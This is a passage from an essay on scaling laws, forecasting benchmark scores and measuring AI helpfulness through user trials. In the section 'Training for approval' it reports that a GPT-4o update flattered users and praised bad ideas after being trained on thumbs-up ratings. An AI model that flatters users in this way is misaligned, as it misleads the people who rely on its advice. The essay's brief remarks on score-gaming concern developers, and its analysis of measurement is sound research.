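This matters because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in computing power. By the 2024 constants, reducing the loss from 1.974 to 1.921 would take about ten times as much. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of training runs. For each set, they looked for constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure, then extended the curves to 300 times the computing power of the largest run. The resulting estimates of the computing power needed to reach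 a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the difference arises because the standard procedure often stops short of the best fit, but on artificial data, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75.

### Forecasts of larger runs

One recent forecast was remarkably accurate given that ambiguity. Marin, a group that trains models in the open, designed a recipe called Delphi that sets a model's size, data and training settings for any budget. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the group fitted a curve to small models and registered its forecast before the largest run, which had 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 1/300 of that run's computing power and came within 0.2% of its final loss.

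The formula in *N* and *D* did much worse on the same models. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted the formula to 81 small Delphi runs and used it to predict the losses of the seven largest. The formula's predictions were off by 0.149 on average, while Marin's own forecasts were off by 0.018. Marin's success therefore supports a law for one recipe more than it supports the general formula.

The general formula may also have the wrong form. It adds the two penalties, so extra data should lower the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this with 404 runs from an earlier project and 134 of their own, and found that extra data helps larger models more. They propose raising the sum of the penalties to a power *k*:

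*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^*k*

If *k* is 1, this is the old formula. On the three largest runs in their own collection, the new formula cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the seven largest in the other collection, it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The choice between the formulas still matters in practice, because at the scale of today's largest models their predictions of the best ratio of data to parameters differ by a factor of a hundred.

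A law must also state the domain in which it holds. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with unusually high losses, all of which had less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refitted the same data without the runs that had the fewest tokens, on the grounds that a power law only appears after enough training. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) tried the formula on many kinds of neural network. On the runs that used the most compute, the formula's errors were about 15 times as large for a network that reads handwritten digits as for one collection of language models. Even within language, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that a smooth curve for all text can hide differences in how fast models improve on different kinds of text.

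So the constants of a loss law are more like the spring constant *k* of a particular spring than the speed of light. They differ between recipes, and anyone who changes the recipe has to measure them again. Within one recipe, the Delphi curve has all five marks of a law.

### From loss to test scores

Hardly anyone uses a language model because it has a low loss. Test scores are closer to what people want, but harder to predict. On a difficult benchmark, small models all score near zero, and then somewhat larger ones suddenly do well. Researchers called abilities that appear this way "emergent abilities".

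In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from how people score the test. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If its chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of solving the problem rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The score seems to jump even though the skill has grown steadily. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) notes that this may not explain every jump, because other researchers have linked some to real changes at particular levels of loss.

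Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, found that a simple formula works for many tests if the ratio of data to parameters stays fixed:

−ln(*Q*) = *A*/*C*^α

Here *Q* is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, and *C* is the computing power used in training. If a model scores 50% and α is 0.3, ten times the computing power would halve −ln(*Q*) and raise the score to about 71%. Another factor of ten would raise it to 84%. The researchers fitted the formula to their smaller models and predicted scores for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average across 12 benchmarks, and by 5.6 on GSM8K.

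In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, however, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse as the models improved. The pattern also depended on the experimental set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments and followed a clean curve in another's.

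These results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks and their own uniform training recipe, and when fitting the formula they left out models that scored close to chance. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation, so even a neat S-shaped curve could count as unpredictable. Still, a developer with a new task can't tell in advance whether it will behave like the 18 predictable tasks or the other 28.

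*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for dealing with models that score zero. The researchers give models varying amounts of help, such as the first part of a worked solution. Even weak models then get some answers right, and their scores rise smoothly with the amount of help. One S-shaped formula relates scores to both computing power and help, and setting the help to zero gives the prediction for the real test.

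The researchers predicted the largest Delphi model's score on GSM8K using only models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. As a hint, a stronger model helped the small models choose each next word. The prediction came within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3. The main comparison covers cases in which some models in a family score zero and others don't, so ordinary curves would probably do better on easier tests. The method also needs worked solutions or a stronger model, and neither is available for a task beyond all current models and experts.

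Another approach first predicts the probability a model gives to the right answer, which rises long before the model starts choosing that answer, and then converts this probability into a score. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) did this for each task separately and predicted an average score of 0.384 for a model that scored 0.387. Krajewski and colleagues argue that such two-step methods accumulate errors from both steps, so researchers have not settled on a form for these laws.

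Some predictors use no fixed equation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict how models' scores on 66 tasks would change. The network's predictions were off by 2.0 points on average, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves. ADeLe also does without an equation, using decision trees to make predictions from the demands of each task. These tools can be more useful than a law, but when one fails, it is hard to tell which assumption was wrong.

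Most of these formulas are fitted to one family of models at a time. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues tried to cover many families with observational scaling laws, which predict scores from abilities inferred from other benchmarks. They hypothesized that families differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into abilities. But these laws don't support "what if" claims well, because nobody set the abilities by experiment, so we can't be sure that raising one would have the predicted effect.

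### Why the doubling of time horizons is a trend

The growth of METR's time horizons has a clear form, repeated doubling, but the doubling period isn't stable. At the average rate since 2019, the horizon would grow to about 3.6 times its length each year, and at the recent rate to about 10 times. The measurements cover mainly software tasks, and nobody has established how long the doubling should continue. New models have kept extending the trend, though faster than the older rate implied.

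The formula also cannot support "what if" claims, because its only input is the date. If every company halved its spending on computing power tomorrow, the predicted horizon for next December would stay the same. To get closer to a law, researchers would have to replace the date with things developers control, such as computing power and training methods, and show that the horizon changes as predicted when developers change them.

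### A mechanics of learning

Even a loss law that works leaves open why the loss falls as it does. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that an explanation is on its way. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, including language models. They call the emerging theory "learning mechanics" because it describes how a network's parameters move during training, much as physics describes how objects move. They want it to start from first principles, make numerical predictions and be open about where it breaks down. Their main reason for optimism is that nothing about training is hidden, since researchers can record every parameter at every step. They point to five strands of evidence:

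1. Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks with only linear layers, for example, learn the strongest patterns in the data first.
2. Very large networks become simpler to analyse if we treat them as infinitely large, as physicists do with the number of particles in a gas.
3. Simple empirical laws describe some overall quantities, such as the loss.
4. Researchers are learning to predict the effects of training settings, so that they can tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one.
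5. Networks with different designs often end up with similar internal representations.

The best example of a law with a derivation concerns how steeply the loss curves around a network's current parameters. Training moves the parameters downhill in steps whose size depends on the learning rate, η. In a simple valley with curvature *s*, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*s*. If η*s* is 0.5, every step halves the distance. If η*s* is 2.5, every step overshoots and ends up 1.5 times as far away on the other side. The parameters settle at the bottom only if *s* is below 2/η. In experiments, the curvature rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. With a learning rate of 0.01 it should level off near 200, and with half that rate near 400. The constant 2 comes from the derivation rather than a fit to data, and researchers have confirmed that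 changing the learning rate changes the plateau as predicted.

This version of the law applies when a network learns from all its data at every step, which is not how companies train language models. More importantly, curvature isn't a kind of quality. Sceptics object that learning mechanics describes averages over the whole of training, not behaviour such as whether a model will give sound medical advice, and that it has mostly explained things people already knew. Simon and colleagues partly agree. They leave the question of what a particular network has learned to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of trained models, and compare its relationship to learning mechanics with that of biology to physics. They also accept that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents of loss laws from the data and the network's design.

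The theory does have some practical use. Delphi's recipe includes a rule for adjusting the learning rate as models grow, which is the kind of rule this research produced, and using a consistent recipe helped make Delphi's losses predictable. But even a complete theory of loss would not explain how loss relates to test scores, or how test scores relate to anything a user cares about.

### When developers aim at the score

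The main objection to any law of model quality is that people will use it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments rely on them to steer the economy. Applied to language models, the argement runs as follows:

1. If a score matters, developers will choose data and training methods that raise it.
2. Some of those choices raise the score without raising the quality it is supposed to measure.
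3. The relation between the score and anything else, such as computing power or usefulness, depends on those choices.
4. So once a regularity in scores becomes important, it will shift.

The premises are plausible, but they show only that a regularity can shift. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Loss laws have held under heavy optimisation because they describe the loss developers reach when they train a model to lower it as far as their budget allows. More optimisation of the same kind therefore doesn't break them. They would break if the test text got into the training data.

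Results for test scores are more varied. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 5,000 models on public leaderboards and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. For each amount of computation, they estimated a boundary that 98% of models should score below. At 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, for example, the boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. They also checked whether a boundary fitted to older models held for newer ones.

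The boundary stayed stable on four of the six benchmarks. The share of newer models below the old boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%, even though developers were competing on these tests. Most of the periods compared were only three months long, so this is evidence of stability over months, not years. The boundary kept rising on the MATH problems and moved somewhat on IFEval.

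The shift in mathematics may have happened because models became better at mathematics for the same amount of initial training, rather than because developers gamed the test. The researchers looked for signs that leading models had inflated scores on the 2025 AIME exam because its problems had leaked into their training data, and found no clear evidence. A real improvement would still break the regularity, but it would help people who use models for mathematics.

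Optimisation can also achieve less than people expect. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, some forecasters expected rapid gains on SWE-bench Verified because many companies train their models to do well on it. The median forecast was that the best score would rise from 72% to 88%, but it rose to 81%.

In other cases, a better score did not mean better quality. The PESQetarian got excellent scores for speech that listeners disliked, and training on material that resembles a test can put a worse language model ahead of a better one. Giving all models the same test-like training removed much of the disagreement between benchmarks, which suggests that differences in preparation were hiding some regularities.

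The objection is therefore strongest against laws that connect a score to a quality, and weaker against laws that connect a score to computing power. The second kind of law can hold even when the first fails. If every company trained its models on word problems to the same degree, scores on GSM8K might still rise smoothly with computing power, and a curve fitted to old models might still predict new ones. Yet the scores could have stopped indicating how well the models handle other kinds of problems. Testing the curve on newer models, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues did, would not reveal this. Researchers would have to test the models on tasks that nobody had trained them for.

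## Helpfulness as a measurable effect on the user

Even tasks that nobody had trained for would show only what a model can do by itself. Someone who asks a model about a tax return wants the return to be correct, and that also depends on what the person asks, understands and does with the answer. It may therefore be better to measure helpfulness by people's results than by the model's answers. This also seems the best way to avoid relying on anyone's opinion, since the arithmetic on a tax return is right or wrong whatever the user thinks of the assistant.

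### Four definitions of helpfulness

Developers often judge helpfulness by user preference, which they measure with votes, as Arena does, or ratings. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, had the coding agent OpenHands ask users for a rating of one to five stars after each piece of work. The study covered 15,000 users, who rated only about 5% of sessions. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven programming benchmarks, yet users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of seven kinds of task. These preferences don't show which model helped more, because a user can give five stars and later find a fault in the code.

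Ratings also vary with the user's history. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people, mostly from online technology communities. Those whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, out of five, than those who came to it from a competitor.

Another definition relies on paid raters, who judge answers to questions they didn't ask. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had about 200 people grade 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The other four grades together accounted for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness, but correctness alone accounted for 72.7% (a correlation of 0.85). To these raters, a helpful answer was more or less a correct one, although a correct answer doesn't help a user who can't understand it.

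Economists might measure helpfulness by what users would pay. People are less likely to spend money carelessly than to give a careless star rating. But the price they accept also depends on their income and their alternatives, so willingness to pay measures how much better the buyer thinks an assistant is than the next best option. Awan and colleagues asked users whether they would keep their plan, downgrade, switch or stop using AI tools if the price rose by 25%. More than 80% of respondents already used at least two assistants, so someone who would switch may find the first assistant very helpful but have another that is about as good.

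Uplift is the difference a system makes to a person's result, whether or not the person likes the system, values it or notices the difference.

### Measuring uplift with a trial

If *Y* is the user's result, uplift is

*U* = E[*Y* with the system] − E[*Y* without it]

where E is the expected value, or the average over many people. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, uplift is a difference between two success rates.

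A person can't do the same task for the first time both with and without the system, so we can't observe one person's uplift. A randomised trial estimates the average uplift instead. People are randomly assigned to use the system or go without it, so the two groups should be alike except for accidental differences, which shrink as the groups grow.

Suppose 62% of people succeed with the system and 50% without it, an uplift of 12 percentage points. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

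√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.50 × 0.50/100) = 0.070

or 7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 26 points, so the trial is inconclusive. The system could be very useful or slightly harmful. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and the interval runs from about 8 to 16, which is clear evidence of a benefit.

An average uplift can hide harm to some users. An uplift of 12 points could mean that 12 people in 100 succeeded who would otherwise have failed, or that 30 did and another 18 failed who would have succeeded without the system. A larger trial wouldn't by itself distinguish these cases, because each person is still in only one group.

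### Plans people liked and plans that worked

Trials would be unnecessary if people could tell beforehand which answer will help them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested this with 126 people and 300 questions, which were either grade-school maths or trivia that required several facts. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each question. A round went like this:

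1. The participant read the question and both plans, and picked the plan that seemed more likely to help.
2. The software gave the participant one of the two plans at random, whatever they had picked.
3. The participant followed it one step at a time, using a calculator or a web search, with a limit of three minutes.
4. The software recorded whether the first answer was right and how long it took.

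The researchers combined accuracy and time into one score per plan, using item response theory to allow for differences in skill. The plan that most participants preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, where chance is 50%. GPT-4o did little better as a judge, with 58.7% and 56.3%. The best predictor was an agent that followed the trivia plans itself. The plan that worked better for the agent was also the more helpful one for people 62.7% of the time.

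These figures probably understate how much people's preferences can tell us. Participants made 4,388 attempts with 600 plans, or about seven per plan, so luck must sometimes have decided which of two similar plans counted as more helpful. But participants got plans at random, and those who got the plan they had picked did about as well as those who got the one they had rejected. This comparison is more convincing because it doesn't depend on which plan counted as more helpful.

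One maths question asked how many three-point shots a basketball player made per game if she scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots per game. The first plan worked with totals for all the games and divided by 15 at the end. The second divided first, which leaves 23 − 4 − 10 = 9 points per game from three-point shots, or three shots. Most people preferred the first plan, but its success rate was 30%, compared with 100% for the second.

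Participants chose between the plans before trying either, and might have chosen better afterwards. But people who vote on chatbot answers often vote before acting on them too.

### Medical decisions with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports an Oxford trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues that measured models' medical knowledge separately from how much their users gained. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-level scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

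The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in these situations. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The uplift from using a model was therefore close to zero for choosing the action and negative for naming a condition.

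The transcripts show how the models' knowledge failed to reach users. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the information. Users then had to choose from the models' suggestions, only 34% of which were correct. Their final lists were hardly better, with 39% of the conditions correct. Two users described the signs of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

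Tests without real users would not have revealed this. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with how well people did with the models. Language models playing the users did better than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with people's results.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache can describe more than a script contains. The models were also much weaker than today's. The trial is good evidence that a model's medical knowledge doesn't automatically reach its users, but poor evidence of how much current chatbots help patients.

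### Timing software developers

METR has tried to measure uplift among programmers since early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, chance decided whether the developer could use AI. The outcome was the proportional change in time:

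*S* = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time without AI] − 1

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' earlier forecasts, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this. Although the developers misjudged AI's effect, they were good at predicting which tasks would take long.

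The result applied to developers who knew large, old projects very well, and Becker and colleagues warned against extending it to other settings or later models. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
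| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

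The benefit may also vary between people and tasks. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reported a pilot that avoids the problem of refusals by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour progress, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result measures the uplift from using a better model and does not show how people would do with no AI.

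Time saved on a task can overstate the value gained. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that seven of its technical staff did AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without AI, but treats this as a rough upper limit on the gain in productivity, because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. If someone uses AI to make an interactive chart in ten minutes that would have taken five hours by hand, the task went 30 times as fast. But if the chart was worth only half an hour of work to them, they gained about 20 minutes. For this reason METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, though this again relies on self-reports, which were badly wrong in the first trial.

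A gain on one task can also fail to increase what a firm delivers to customers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output didn't rise to match. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a similar gap between code written and software released. Measuring uplift by the amount of code written will therefore give a higher result than measuring it by finished software.

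### Training for approval

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened another reward that had limited sycophancy.

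The update had passed its automated tests, and users in a small comparison before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on these results, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

The PESQetarian exploited a program that predicted listeners' opinions. GPT-4o's training used real opinions, so better predictions of approval wouldn't have solved the problem. A person who hears that a poor business plan is brilliant may honestly like the answer. Nobody measured what happened to such people's plans, so we can't tell from this episode how much harm the flattery did. The testers' unease and the users' complaints were also subjective impressions, and they were right, so the episode isn't a simple case against such impressions.

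### The argument that no judgement is needed

If approval is an unreliable guide to benefit, it is tempting to leave opinions out altogether. The argument for doing so goes like this:

1. To help people is to have a good effect on their ends, the things they are trying to achieve.
2. An evaluator can fix those ends before anyone uses the system.
3. Clocks, answer keys and other records can show the result without a rater.
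4. So an evaluator can measure helpfulness without anyone's judgement.

METR's pilot comes close to this. The end was a faster program and a computer could time it. Other requests are harder.

A student who asks a language model for an essay may want to hand something in on Friday, get a good mark or learn to write. A hypothetical trial of the model's helpfulness could give opposite results depending on which of these goals it measured.

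| Outcome | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Handed in on time | 95% | 80% |
| Average mark for the essay | 68 | 62 |
| Average mark in an exam three months later, without AI | 55 | 59 |

The evaluator can specify all three outcomes in advance, and a computer can record the hand-in time, though someone has to mark the essays and exams. But these measurements can't settle which outcome matters most. The student may sincerely care about meeting Friday's deadline, while the university and perhaps the student's older self care about the exam. The argument assumes that people have settled goals, but this student's goals conflict.

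When a person who has found a lump wants reassurance, the evaluator has to ask whether they feel calmer, because no instrument measures calm. The person can report being less frightened than yesterday without giving any opinion of the chatbot. A bigger problem is that a chatbot could calm people by telling them every lump is harmless, and most people want to be reassured only if there is good reason. An evaluator could also measure whether people who needed a doctor saw one in time, but doctors would have to judge who needed one.

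With open-ended creative requests, it may be impossible to set the user's goal beforehand. Suppose a woman asks for help with a ghost story, sees a few drafts and realises that she would rather write about her grandmother. The conversation would count as a failure in a trial whose goal was "a finished ghost story", although it may have helped her a lot. The evaluator could choose a looser goal, such as having a story she is glad of a month later, but then the outcome being measured is her own judgement. Sales figures don't depend on her judgement, but they would be a poor measure if she doesn't want to sell the story, which may be the case.

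The argument therefore works best when people know what they want, find out soon whether they got it, and get a result that others can check. Many requests about software and arithmetic meet these conditions. Even then, the conclusion is too strong, because the argument removes only judgements about the answers.

### Whether fixing the choices in advance is enough

Before a trial starts, someone still has to choose the ends, the comparison and the time span. The essay example shows how ends and time spans can reverse a result. The comparison matters just as much. If 70% of people succeed with a new model, 62% with an old one and 50% with no help, the new model's uplift is 8 points over the old model or 20 points over no help. In the Oxford trial, the control group could search the web. If they had been limited to their own knowledge, the chatbots might have looked better.

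The choice of ends is also partly moral. Safety researchers use "uplift" for the help a model gives to someone trying to make a biological weapon, where a large effect is bad. People are also entitled to care about more than efficiency, and some would rather have a pleasant conversation than a faster answer. Balepur, Shu and colleagues warn that a system built only to maximise measured benefit could become paternalistic.

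Fixing these choices in advance prevents a common form of cheating, sometimes unintentional, in which an evaluator sees the results and then chooses which outcome to report. If a system affects none of 20 unrelated outcomes, on average one will still look significant at the usual 5% level. Fixing the choices early also lets other teams repeat the trial and keeps the judge's taste from affecting the scores. In the Oxford trial, doctors agreed on the right course of action before any participant used a chatbot.

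Fixing the outcome in advance makes a trial fair to the systems it compares, but the outcome can still be a bad choice. If OpenAI had announced beforehand that it would judge its update by users' approval, the update would still have passed. The choice of outcome therefore needs a separate justification.

It seems best to state the study's design choices along with the result. Other researchers can check the claim that "three 2024 models did not help UK adults choose the right level of care in ten scripted cases, compared with their usual methods." Readers who care about anxiety or waiting times can also see that the trial didn't address them. The claim that "chatbots are unhelpful for medical questions" goes well beyond the Oxford data.

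Evaluators could also let users choose their own goals. METR did this by having developers choose tasks from their own work, which made the results more relevant to the developers but also let them withhold the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. A fixed task prevents this, but then the evaluator chooses the goal.

### Cost, delay and newer models

Trials are expensive because they need people, whereas a benchmark can run overnight. The study of plans cost $4,000, even though each question took at most three minutes. METR paid about $74,000 in its first trial, for nearly 500 hours of work at $150 an hour. Such costs help explain why Balepur and colleagues found that only two of 31 papers on personalised AI from a 2025 conference included studies with real users.

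Statistical methods can reduce the number of user ratings needed. Chen and colleagues trained a program to predict star ratings from features of a session, then used real ratings to correct its errors, much as evaluators can correct an LLM judge. This made the confidence intervals nearly 40% narrower, which would otherwise take almost three times as many ratings. The same method could work with recorded outcomes instead of stars. It assumes that sessions with known ratings or outcomes resemble the rest, but in this study people who gave ratings had sent noticeably more messages than people who didn't.

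Delay is harder to fix. At the recent pace, if a trial takes a year to run and publish, the models it tested will have time horizons more than three doublings behind those of the newest models. We can't estimate a newer model's uplift by scaling the old result with benchmark scores. The models in the Oxford trial already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could hardly have improved that figure. To help users more, a model would have to draw out the symptoms they leave out and give advice that is hard to misread. Newer models may well do this, but exam scores don't measure either skill.

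One way to keep up is to compare each new model with the last, as METR's pilot did, and multiply the results. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, and Fable 5 made them 1.8 times as fast as Opus did, then Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast as they were without AI. But this calculation is valid only if both figures come from similar people doing similar work, and an error in any comparison carries into the final figure. The first comparison also needs people who are willing to work without AI, and METR already has trouble finding them.
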